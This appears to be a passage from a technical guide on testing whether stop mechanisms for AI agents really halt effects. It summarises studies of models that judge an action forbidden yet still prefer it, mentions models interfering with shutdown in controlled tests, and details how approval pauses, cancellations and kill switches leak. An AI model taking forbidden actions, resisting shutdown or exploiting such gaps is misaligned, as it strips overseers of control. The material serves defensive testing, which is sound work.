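*SAYS BLOCK, STILL ACTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three open-weight models to find out why a model can judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer it. Each scenario had two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked under a stated policy. In the other, it chose its next action from several tool calls. Across 60 scenarios in which the action was feasible but forbidden, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that it should be blocked but still preferred it in 16, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

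The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in the direction that pushes the judgement towards "block". The judgement shifted strongly, but the preference for the forbidden action barely changed. At a standard strength, the effect on that preference was between 1 and 4 per cent of the effect of directly altering the activity that drives the choice of action. So in these models, getting the judgement right does little by itself to change the choice.

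The models did not execute anything in this study. Chen and colleagues measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the competing tool calls. The models are also fairly small, and Gemma's 60 out of 60 may mean that it ignored the policy when choosing. When Chen and colleagues supplied the verdict "block" themselves, as text, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. A harness could therefore ask the model for a judgement first and feed the answer back. It would be safer for the harness to read the verdict and refuse the tool call itself. The model's judgement would then be a trigger that a tester can check in the ordinary way.

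Users also withdraw part of a request, for instance by telling the refund agent halfway through to forget the mug and refund only the lamp. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on 165 web tasks with six models. They let an agent work on the original request, inserted the user's new message 60 per cent of the way through, and checked the final result against the revised request. In the version they call retraction, the user drops only a detail or a restriction from the task.

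After a retraction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 85 of the 165 tasks correctly and Mistral Large 3 completed 32, with the other four models in between. Without the new message, Claude would have satisfied the revised request in 50 tasks and Mistral in 21. (The caption of the table of retraction results swaps two outcome labels; these counts follow the definitions in the main text, which fit the paper's other results.) The message clearly helped, but most models still failed most tasks. It is uncertain how many of these failures came from the interruption, because Zou and colleagues did not run the agents with the revised request from the start, and some tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption.

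The worked example is more informative about stopping. An agent was comparing travel times on a map when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and bases its answer on the old route. A refund agent could fail the same way if it agreed to leave out the mug but submitted a list that still included it.

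In controlled tests, some models have gone further and interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A model's tendency to stop on its own is still useful. It can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a request that contradicts itself, and it may prevent some mistakes before any breaker is needed. But it varies with the model, the wording and the kind of problem, so it can't replace a trigger in the harness that works whatever the model does. It can also invalidate a trial of that trigger, because if the model doesn't request the mistaken refund, the breaker has nothing to stop. The simplest solution is to replace the model in these trials with a short script that keeps requesting refunds whatever reply it receives.

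## Checking that the stop halts real effects

The script that replaces the model in trigger tests can also drive a test of the stop itself. Once a stop has fired, the harness determines which calls still run, and it handles a scripted refund request exactly like one from a model. The procedure is short:

1. Build the smallest workflow that uses the stop. It needs one approval gate, cancellation or timeout, and one or two harmless tools in place of the payment provider and the courier.
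2. Have each tool write a timestamped line to a log at its commit point.
3. Decide what counts as a failure before running anything.
4. Start the tools, trigger the stop while an effect is still pending, and record when the caller learns of the stop.
5. Keep watching for as long as the slowest retry or queue could take, and count the lines written after the stop.

Khan tested six agent frameworks in this way. The workflows were ordinary functions, so the probes needed no model, which would only have added randomness. Testing a stop that relies on a model's cooperation does require a model, because the result varies between models. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, for example, Gemini detected a halt message in a tool's output and stopped, while OpenAI's models rarely detected it.

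This kind of probe shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in use. Writing a line to a local log may also seem too unlike making a payment to be a convincing test, so Khan had one tool send a real web request to a local server during an approval pause. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

### Results for six frameworks

In the table, "yes" means the framework failed the probe. A worker thread is a separate line of execution where a framework runs ordinary functions that block while they wait. Asynchronous code returns control whenever it waits, which gives the framework a chance to cancel it.

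| Framework and version | Another action runs during an approval pause | An earlier action repeats on resume | An effect lands after cancellation | An effect lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
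| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no gate before execution | No result | Yes | No, but the report comes only after the late effect |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes, even in asynchronous code | Yes |

Five frameworks can pause before an action, but all five let another action in the same step go ahead during the pause. LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test.

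Suppose the refund agent requests a payment and a courier booking in the same turn, and only the payment has an approval gate. The framework starts both. The gate suspends the payment, but the courier accepts the booking before a member of staff sees the approval request. Rejecting the payment cannot prevent the booking, however quickly staff respond, because in Khan's probes the action without a gate finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision.

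The probe shows that pausing one action does not pause the run. It doesn't show that an action escapes its own gate, because the gate was on one branch and the side effect on another. Khan's example of an operator who requires approval for a refund and finds that the refund did not wait therefore suggests more than the probe showed. The result still matters for the refund agent, where a single approval should cover five changes. If the developer attaches the gate to the payment alone, the other four can go ahead before anyone decides.

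LangGraph divides a workflow into pieces of code called nodes, and actions repeat on resume because it reruns the paused node from the beginning. If the node paid a refund before asking for approval, it pays the refund again when it resumes. The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by storing the results of completed work in the saved state, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, documents the rerun and tells developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, one developer complains that splitting a node in two to avoid the repeat feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

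Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. When a program cancels a Python run, asynchronous code stops at the next point where it waits. A function on a worker thread has no such point, so the framework stops waiting for it and reports the cancellation while the thread carries on and completes the payment. JavaScript has no way to interrupt asynchronous work that has already started, so LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code. A test with an asynchronous stand-in therefore proves little if the real payment tool is an ordinary blocking function.

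The frameworks differed most on timeouts. OpenAI's framework does not allow its built-in timeout on an ordinary blocking tool, where the timeout could not be enforced. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the overdue work has finished. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside. Their failures occurred under this common workaround and are not evidence of a broken built-in feature.

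### Which actions escape the pause

The results from hand-built probes could depend on an unusual arrangement of steps, so Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes, including one approval gate in a random position and one to three nodes with side effects. LangGraph runs all the ready nodes together in a round, and starts the next round when they have finished.

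| Position of the effect | Effects that landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| In parallel with the gate, same round | 577 of 577 |
| In parallel with the gate, later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The leak therefore always happens in the round in which the pause begins, and only in that round. This suggests that developers can fix it without new software by moving every effect that should wait for the decision to a point after the gate on the same branch, where LangGraph held all 363. Khan ran the random workflows only in LangGraph, so users of the other frameworks would have to check whether the same arrangement works there.

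Another possible remedy is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, a widely used engine of this type, after switching off its automatic retries so that they could not create duplicates. After a forced restart and a full replay of the workflow's history, Temporal had not repeated the earlier effect.

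Temporal did not solve the other problems. An action running in parallel with the approval wait went ahead, and work that had passed its deadline still took effect after the timeout. Cancellation reached a blocking tool only if the tool regularly signaled to Temporal that it was alive, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its reply to that signal. A tool that didn't send the signal completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents how it handles cancellation and timeouts and never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. A company that moves its agent to Temporal still has to implement the stop itself.

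### How often models trigger the leak

An action can proceed despite the pause only if it runs in parallel with the gate. In some workflows the developer sets up the parallelism in advance, while in others it depends on whether the model issues several tool calls in one turn.

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a lookup in 14 per cent of the runs in which it made the consequential call. The rate was 8 per cent for Llama 3.3, 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of one clean-up task but in none of the runs of a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34 of 100.

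A low rate of combined calls does not necessarily mean that a model is being careful. Khan first reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. In those tests, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls. Khan then removed the consequential tool from one task, leaving only two lookups. GPT-4o combined the lookups in 12 of 15 trials, while the other three models never did in 90 trials, even though the lookups gave them no reason for caution. When Khan used a different provider, Llama combined the calls in 57 of the 63 clean-up runs in which it made the consequential call.

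Khan next connected live models to LangGraph for three of the tasks that tended to produce combined calls. An effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened in every run where the model combined the calls. With GPT-4o, it also happened in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

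The 215 leaks confirm that the framework behaves the same way when a live model triggers the workflow. Otherwise, they measure how often models combine calls on tasks chosen to encourage it. The models combined a consequential call with harmless lookups, and Khan's software then ran a fixed workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the pause had been on the consequential action itself, only the lookups would have gone ahead, so these numbers don't estimate how often a refund with its own approval gate would escape it.

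Two changes in the same turn are more dangerous, as with the payment and the courier booking. Khan looked for such turns among 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 consequential turns, and Claude in none of its 19. With only 19 turns, Claude's true rate could be as high as about 15 per cent.

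These models usually make one change at a time on these tasks, but the frameworks do not enforce this. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consisted of two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes. The refund agent makes five changes, so its developer should assume that it will sometimes request them together. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine calls more or less often.

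Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 reports of stop failures by other users. Six concerned repeats on resume, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned several approval pauses open at once. None of those five described an action going ahead while an approval was pending. So far, the only evidence that this happens comes from Khan's experiments, though operators may not notice when it does.

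### Whether the frameworks promised a full stop

Some of the frameworks' documentation supports Khan against the objection that they never promised a full stop. LangChain describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points" (the graph is the whole workflow). OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". In the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how to pause one part of a workflow while the rest continued, and a reply explained that the pause applies to the whole run. A LangGraph maintainer has also filed an issue asking for a proper barrier when several pauses are open at once.

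Other documentation supports the developers. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide for the JavaScript version of its framework, explains that a call awaiting approval does not execute and that the run pauses "at the end of that turn". A careful reader could infer that other calls in the turn go ahead. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, the user gui asked how a failed safety check could stop an agent running beside it. Someone replied that an approval pause never stops a parallel branch, whereas an error raised in one branch cancels the others, and recommended running the check before the agent if no leakage is acceptable.

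Some designers deliberately let other work continue. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business agents, the agent can work on other tasks while a request awaits approval, so that one risky operation does not delay the whole session. This is sensible for unrelated work, and Khan does not want unrelated branches to wait either.

The objection is a fair answer to the charge that the frameworks are defective, especially for actions that nobody marked for approval. It doesn't help an operator who took "the run pauses" literally, because the courier still comes. Frameworks can also make the choice explicit. Strands Agents, which Khan did not test, documents one pause for a single tool call and another that holds a whole batch before any call in it executes. A shop that wants one approval to cover five changes would need the second kind, and should still test it.

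No framework's maintainers appear to have replied publicly to the paper. By July 2026 the LangGraph project had merged a partial fix for single pauses and closed three bugs in the handling of parallel ones, but the request for a general barrier was still open. LangChain's later documentation, for LangGraph 1.2.12, advises developers to recheck prices and stock after a long pause. It explains how to answer several parallel pauses but doesn't warn that a parallel branch can act during a pause.

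Work on a fault that Khan reported to the project separately has progressed further. A crash while LangGraph is saving its state can make it repeat a completed effect on one machine and not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would correct the order in which LangGraph saves its data. This outside confirmation is useful because Khan, an independent researcher, wrote the paper alone and built the gate it proposes as a remedy. Khan repeated the framework probes in at least three computing environments and released the code for review, but nobody else appears to have published a replication of the full set.

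### A gate outside the framework

If a framework runs branches in parallel and a pending approval pauses only its own branch, the other branches must wait, act during the pause, or be checked immediately before each effect. Khan built a separate program, SoundGate, to do this check. A short wrapper around each tool requests permission from the gate and performs the action only if the gate allows it. Because the gate runs outside the framework, it can block an action that the framework has failed to stop.

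Each request carries the number of the run, an idempotency key for the effect, and a mark showing whether the effect needs approval. The gate checks them in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the request.
2. If it has already released an effect with the same run number and key, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the effect, it refuses the request.
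4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

Suppose staff cancel a refund while a worker thread is preparing the payment. The thread keeps running, but the gate blocks its payment request at step 1. If LangGraph reruns a node and requests the same payment again, the gate blocks the second request at step 2, provided both requests use the same key. If the program creates a new key for every attempt, step 2 won't block duplicates.

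In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure that the probes had found in the six frameworks and released legitimate effects after approval. It let nothing through during the pause in the 1,200 live runs. After Khan killed the gate and restarted it from its log, it still blocked duplicates and the effects of cancelled runs. While the gate is down, the wrapper blocks every action, so an outage stops the refunds instead of letting them through unchecked.

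Khan also tested whether the gate interferes with ordinary work. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes with immediate approval, the gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a median delay of about one millisecond. The gated and ungated episodes had different outcomes in eight cases, and the gated episode did better in three of them. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the model and the simulated customer, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing. But 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

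The comparison with and without the gate is not quite even. The gate held the parallel action because the wrapper had marked it as needing approval, whereas in the frameworks' own runs the action had no approval requirement. The gate's rules don't record whether a run is paused, so at step 5 the gate allows any unmarked effect, even if the rest of the run is waiting for a decision. Somebody still has to list the effects and mark those that must wait.

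The protection also works only if every effect passes through the gate, as Khan openly states. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool acts unchecked. Khan therefore tested ways to make Linux block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error on first use, which is much easier to notice than an action that silently bypasses the gate. In a real shop, an approved payment would still need a route out, for example through a relay next to the gate. Writing to shared files needs a separate block because it doesn't use the network.

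Even with complete coverage, a payment can still go through if staff press Stop in the short time after the gate releases it and before the payment provider accepts it. A tester can check this case by making the stand-in provider wait a few seconds before accepting, and pressing Stop during the wait.

### How long a stop takes

Many stops work only after a delay, so a pass or fail result is not enough. Stop latency is the time from the stop command to the run's last committed effect. Effects per stop is the number of effects that commit during that time. If an agent produces effects at a steady rate, the expected number of effects per stop is that rate multiplied by the average time the agent keeps running after the command.

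tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a post on a software blog, describes how the delay builds up when a switch is a setting on a web dashboard. The change takes one to three seconds to reach copies of the settings database in other regions. A cache may go on serving the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds. The agent's software typically asks for the current value once a minute. The post gives no source for these figures, so they show where to look for delay, and each company has to measure its own. It recommends timing from the key press to the last request served. For an agent, the last committed effect is a better end point, because a queued job may commit long after the last request.

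In this invented example, the shop's agent is sending 20 mistaken $80 refunds a minute, and the harness checks the switch every 60 seconds. If someone presses the switch at a random moment, the next check comes 30 seconds later on average and 60 seconds later at most. The second row adds a cache that refreshes every 30 seconds, independently of the harness's checks.

| Path of the stop command | Average | Worst case |
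|---|---|---|
| Harness checks every 60 seconds | 30 seconds, 10 refunds, $800 | 60 seconds, 20 refunds, $1,600 |
| The same, behind the cache | 45 seconds, 15 refunds, $1,200 | 90 seconds, 30 refunds, $2,400 |

The requirements for the refund agent allowed five seconds before the harness reports "stopped". With a check every 60 seconds and no cache, only about one press in twelve would meet that limit. A single trial could meet it by chance if the tester pressed just before a check. Testers should therefore spread their presses over the whole cycle and include one immediately after a check to measure the worst case.

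Latency can increase while the number of effects per stop stays the same. Suppose ten processes share the 20 refunds a minute, and each checks the switch once a minute on its own schedule. Each process runs for another 30 seconds on average, so the expected loss is still 10 refunds. But the stop is complete only when the last process has checked, which takes 60 × 10/11, or about 55 seconds on average. A tester who reported only latency would conclude that the stop had become almost twice as bad, even though the expected loss hadn't changed.

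The shop can reduce the damage in two ways. It can send the stop command directly to the harness, and if the command arrives within a second, at most one more refund goes out at this rate. It can also limit refunds to five a minute, evenly spaced, which would cut the worst case without the cache from 20 refunds to 5. The tianpan.co post suggests writing the expected delay into the emergency instructions, so that staff know when to give up on the switch and try something stronger.

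### Queued jobs, child agents and live credentials

Some work continues because it no longer belongs to the process that the operator stopped. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises risk-management guidelines from Berkeley for treating shutdown as the end of a single entity. The article argues that by the time someone presses the switch, an agent may have delegated tasks to other agents, given them access keys and started work in parallel, and that stopping the original agent does not stop the others. It offers no measurements, but the public reports that Khan collected include one about a cancellation that failed to reach the deepest active agent and another about a LangGraph sub-workflow that kept running after its cancellation.

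To test queued jobs, the tester has the refund agent queue a shipping job with its usual ten-minute delay, stops the run at once, and watches the courier's list for two hours. If the stop works by deleting waiting jobs, the tester should also trigger it just after a worker has picked up a job, when that job is no longer in the queue. It is safer if the worker also checks for a cancelled run immediately before booking the courier. An external gate can make this check, but only if the job still carries the original run number.

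To test whether a stop reaches child agents, the tester writes a scripted parent that starts a child, which starts a child of its own. Each writes its name to a shared log once a second. The tester stops only the parent and checks which names keep appearing. The test should include a child on another machine, since stopping a process on one machine does not by itself stop a process on another. It should also run long enough to show whether any supervising software restarts stopped processes.

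A framework may include child agents in one feature but not in another. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's framework, approval requests from nested agents appear in the outer run, where staff can answer them. Cancelling the outer run may still not stop the nested agents, so this needs a separate probe. SoundGate cancels by run number, so a child with a different number would keep its permission to act. The harness should also keep its list of children outside the parent, because stopping the parent may otherwise destroy the only record of which children to stop.

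A surviving child can do little without a working login. To check that the stop cuts off this access, the tester copies the child's access token, triggers the stop, and then uses the copy from another machine to make a harmless request every few seconds until the service refuses. Some services look up each token and reject a revoked one at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued for an hour works for the full hour even if an administrator revokes it sooner. The tester should also try to renew the token, because a child that holds a longer-lived credential it can exchange for new tokens can keep going after the first one expires.

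## Switching the mechanism off to see whether it matters

Suppose a tester presses Stop on the refund agent in 200 runs, and a harmful effect follows in only six of them. These runs alone can't show how much the stop helped, because the refunds might have ended without it. The agent may have had nothing left to refund, the model may have corrected its own mistake, the payment provider may have declined the payments, or a spending limit may have tripped at about the same moment. To find that out, the tester has to repeat the runs with the stop switched off. Researchers call this an ablation, which means removing or disabling one component and comparing what happens with and without it.

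In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated upgrades to a robot's skills and found that rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases in which a new version began to drift after activation. That figure alone doesn't show how many of these cases would have recovered without a rollback. The team also compared upgrades with and without its whole set of safeguards. Unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the sixth and last round without the safeguards, and there were none in any round with them. This is evidence for the set as a whole, but probably not much evidence for rollback, which is used mainly after a version has been activated.

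### Four groups of runs

The effect of a stop is the rate of harmful effects after the trigger with the stop off, minus the rate with it on:

effect = P(harm after trigger | stop off) − P(harm after trigger | stop on)

"Harm after trigger" has to mean the same thing in both groups. With the stop off, the harness never reports "stopped", so the tester can't start counting from that report. The tester can instead count from the moment somebody presses Stop, using the time limits in the refund agent's requirements. A run in either group is then harmful if any of the five effects commits between five seconds and two hours after the press.

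Two more groups of runs have no trigger at all, which makes four:

| | Somebody presses Stop | Nobody presses Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on | How much harm still gets through? | Does ordinary work go through normally? |
| Stop off | How much harm would have happened anyway? | How does ordinary work go without the stop? |

The runs without a trigger show whether the stop causes problems when nobody needs it, for instance if its checks delay refunds or block legitimate ones. They can also show whether part of the stop's apparent effect comes from something else. For example, the agent might make fewer mistaken refunds with the stop installed, even when nobody presses it, because its prompt mentions that staff are watching.

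Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used essentially this design in *Safety Does Not Compose* to test LoopHarness, a set of five safeguards for agents that work through a series of tasks unattended. They ran 200 episodes of each of five attacks, labelled A11 to A15, in simulated tool environments. Each attack episode had a clean twin with the same target task but no violation.

| | Attack succeeded | Clean target task completed |
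|---|---|---|
| LoopHarness on | 0.1% | 96.9% |
| LoopHarness off | 97.6% | 97.3% |

The safeguards thus reduced successful attacks by 97.5 percentage points and ordinary work by 0.4 points. The effect is less impressive than it looks, because each attack breaks a rule that one of the five safeguards exists to enforce. Wu and colleagues present the result as a test of those rules and do not claim that it applies to other attacks. They also used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

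The groups should share the same tasks, the same starting data and, where possible, the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Ideally, two matched runs are then identical until the trigger, and any later difference comes from the stop. Live models make this hard because their randomness can change the outcome even when the safeguard does nothing, as apparently happened in Khan's trials of the external gate. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the models' responses and reusing them whenever an identical request came up. The refund agent avoids the problem because a script stands in for the model. If a test needs a live model, the tester should alternate between runs with the stop on and runs with it off, so that a model update during testing affects both groups.

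It is usually best to switch off only the enforcement. In this log-only version, the harness still receives the stop command or computes the breaker's count, and it records when it would have stopped the agent, but it lets the agent continue. Without that record, someone testing an automatic breaker couldn't tell which runs with the breaker off would have been stopped, or when. The log-only version also keeps any delay that the checks add. The tester should compare only the first trigger in each run, because a working stop ends the run there, while the matching log-only run continues and may set off the trigger repeatedly.

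Recording a problem should not prevent it. Wu and colleagues tested a comparison version that audited each episode only after it had ended, and attacks succeeded in 97.6 per cent of episodes, the same rate as without the audit.

The runs with the stop off deliberately let harmful effects through, so they should take place in an isolated copy of the system with simulated services. The shop would need stand-ins for the payment provider and the courier, a test mailbox and a copy of the databases with invented customers. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, took this precaution with their software for running agent programs that other people have published. They removed each safeguard in its own copy of the source code and replaced the models and outside services with simulators. Every test process confirmed which version it was running, and it refused and logged any attempt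 to reach the real network. The released software has no setting that can switch a safeguard off, which is sensible because an attacker or a malfunctioning agent could use one to disable the stop.

### Three invented results

In each of the following cases, the shop's tester makes 200 runs per group, and somebody presses Stop in all of them.

| | Harmful runs, stop on | Harmful runs, stop off | Effect |
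|---|---|---|---|
| Working stop | 6 of 200 (3%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 72 points |
| Paper stop | 148 of 200 (74%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1 point |

With the working stop, 194 runs were harmless. About 50 of those would have been harmless without it, so the stop prevented harm in about 144.

The paper stop has a button, a handler and documentation, but it changes almost nothing. The difference of two runs in 200 could easily be chance. Even so, 52 of the 200 runs with the stop on were harmless, so a single demonstration to the shop's management would have about one chance in four of looking like a success. The comparison doesn't show why the stop fails. If the harness logged a trigger in all 200 runs, the command arrived and the fault lies further along, perhaps in a queue it never reaches. If the log is empty, the tester should look at the button first.

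In the last case, the shop has two stops. One cancels the agent's loop, and the other is an external gate that blocks payments and bookings for a cancelled run.

| Cancellation | External gate | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Off | On | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| On | Off | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Off | Off | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Removing the cancellation raises the harm by one percentage point, and removing the gate raises it by two. A tester who tried only these removals might conclude that both mechanisms are as useless as the paper stop, and a developer might then delete both, raising the harm from 2 per cent to 75. Either stop prevents most of the harm when the other is missing, so their combined effect of 73 points appears only when a tester removes both.

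The differences alone can mislead because they hide whether harm was common or rare. With the paper stop, harm was common whether the stop was on or off. Here it stays rare when only one stop is off, so either something else must be preventing it or the runs contained nothing to stop. Removing both stops shows which explanation is right, because the agent would do no harm in the last row if it had no refunds left to send.

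The four rows also show that the two stops tend to fail in the same runs. Harm was possible in about 150 of the 200 runs. The gate alone let through 6 of those (4 per cent), and the cancellation alone let through 8 (about 5 per cent). If they failed independently, both would fail in about 0.2 per cent of the 150 runs, which is less than one run, but both failed in four. A likely explanation is that the payment provider had accepted those refunds before either stop could act, in which case a third stop of the same kind would not help.

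Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of mechanisms grows, since five mechanisms can be on or off in 32 ways. A reasonable minimum is to test with all mechanisms on, with all of them off, and with each one removed on its own. Testing each mechanism alone is also worthwhile because it shows what that mechanism can do without the others. The tester can add pairs of mechanisms that seem likely to catch the same problem.

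### Safeguards that overlap or depend on each other

The study by Fenoglio and colleagues shows how overlap affects real removal tests. They prepared 716 violations of the rules their software enforces, such as a package altered after signing, and 295 legitimate runs that followed the same paths. The complete software blocked every violation and accepted every legitimate run. They then repeated every test with each of eight safeguards removed.

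An overall score would have hidden the damage. Removing the check on whether the user trusts a package's publisher let through 12 of the 14 violations aimed at that check. The overall blocking rate fell only from 100 to 98.3 per cent, because the other 702 violations didn't involve publishers. The shop would miss a failure in its refund gate the same way if it tested the gate on 14 bad refunds mixed with several hundred other faults and reported a single percentage.

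Even the results for one kind of violation can understate what a safeguard does. Without the check on whether the user's system meets a package's requirements, the software still blocked 76.5 per cent of the violations aimed at that check. Fenoglio and colleagues had left some related checks in place, and they warn that the remaining protection may disappear once all checks of the same type are removed. Safeguards also overlapped across groups of violations. Removing the check that re-examines the approved plan just before execution let through most of the violations aimed at it, and also 16 of the 34 aimed at user consent.

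Their scoring rule is worth copying. They counted a violation as blocked only if the software explicitly refused it before the forbidden step. They put runs that crashed before that step in a separate category, which stayed empty. Without this rule, a working stop can look useless if it is removed carelessly. For example, if deleting the refund agent's stop also breaks its payment tool, no refunds go out in the runs with the stop off, and the measured effect is zero.

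A protection can also need two safeguards, so that removing either one destroys it. Wu and colleagues found such a case when they removed the five parts of LoopHarness one at a time. Three of the removals exposed the system to one attack each. Removing the component that remembers risk from earlier steps raised the success rate of attack A14 from 0 to 97.0 per cent. Removing the governor, which decides what the agent may still do, raised A14 by the same amount and also raised attack A15 from 0.5 to 97.0 per cent.

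The reason is that the memory stores a risk score from the earlier warning and the governor blocks risky work when that score is too high, so preventing the attack requires both. Adding up the effects of removing each one separately would therefore count the protection against A14 twice. The same applies to the shop's breaker, where one piece of code counts suspicious refunds and another blocks them. Removing either piece would disable the breaker, so the tester should report them as one mechanism with two parts.

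Weakening a component is sometimes more informative than removing it. Wu and colleagues tried three versions of the risk memory on A14 and changed nothing else. An early warning set the risk score to 0.8. After some uneventful steps, the agent attempted an action that the governor should block if the score was still at least 0.5. One version kept the score permanently, one multiplied it by 0.7 after every step, and one discarded it immediately.

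| Uneventful steps | Score forgotten at once | Score fades | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The fading score was 0.56 after one step and fell below the threshold, to 0.39, after two. In a test with only one uneventful step, the fading version would have scored as well as the permanent one. Anyone testing a stop with a time limit, such as a cancellation that expires, should likewise vary the delay before the harmful action.

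The permanent version has a serious drawback that shows up only in runs without an attack. Nothing in LoopHarness can clear the score once it has locked. In a separate test of this situation, its completion rate across all the tasks in an episode was zero. The researchers conclude that LoopHarness needs an authenticated way for someone to clear the score. A shop whose breaker can trip but never reset would have the same problem, and staff would probably bypass it.

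### Removing a recovery mechanism

Recovery can be tested the same way, by comparing how often the system recovers with and without the mechanism. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a control layer for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. The layer checks permissions, monitors the robot's actions, manages recovery and requests human approval. They removed one component at a time and ran 200 trials with each of five seeds. The robot recovered from 93.0 per cent of the failures the researchers caused when the whole layer was in place, and from 31.1 per cent without the recovery manager.

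The recovery manager therefore accounts for about 62 percentage points of the 93 per cent success rate. In a separate experiment in the same study, a robot with no control layer recovered from 33.4 per cent of failures. About a third of these failures evidently resolved themselves or needed only a simple retry, and in a test without a comparison they would be counted as successes for any recovery mechanism.

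The 62 points come from a simulation in which chance largely determines whether rollback works. For the skills that support rollback, each attempt succeeds with a probability between 88 and 92 per cent. The watcher, which looks for violations while the robot is moving, likewise detects them with a probability that the researchers set for each environment. The results therefore show how the parts of the design work together under assumed success rates, but not whether a real arm that has dropped a glass can return to a safe position.

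Qin and colleagues also removed the watcher. The system then detected no violations during execution, but recovery fell only from 93.0 to 89.9 per cent. In a real system, recovery cannot begin until something triggers it. The simulation seems to pass failures directly to the recovery manager, so the experiment tests how well the manager works once called, but not whether a failure would trigger it. For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake would be to start every test rollback by hand and then assume that the automatic trigger works too.

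The watcher also shows why testers need to define "off". With the watcher removed, the robot continued unsafely after every violation. In a different experiment, Qin and colleagues left it in place but set its sensitivity to zero. It detected nothing, yet the robot continued unsafely in only 79.6 per cent of cases. The measured effect of the working watcher would differ by about 20 percentage points depending on which of these versions a tester compared it with.

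Some ablations have only one possible result. Qin and colleagues also tested the approval component with requests that lacked the required approval. The system blocked all of them with the component and none without it. No other part of the simulation checked for approval, so this result followed from the design. It is useful confirmation that the code works as intended, but it is not evidence about how approval works with real staff, because the simulation drew the approvals at random.

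Removing a rollback can even appear to help. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested a simple agent that searches for text passages and updates a numerical state after each search. The experiment made the search tool answer the wrong question from the fifth step onwards. A controller was supposed to detect when the agent's state no longer matched the evidence, and to recover by switching to another tool, giving new evidence less weight, or rolling the state back towards an earlier one. Each version of the controller ran for 120 episodes.

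| Version | Episodes with a detected problem | Recovered, as a share of those | Average steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 79% | 3% | 4.00 |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% | 9.62 |
| Without reduced weight for new evidence | 100% | 19% | 4.00 |
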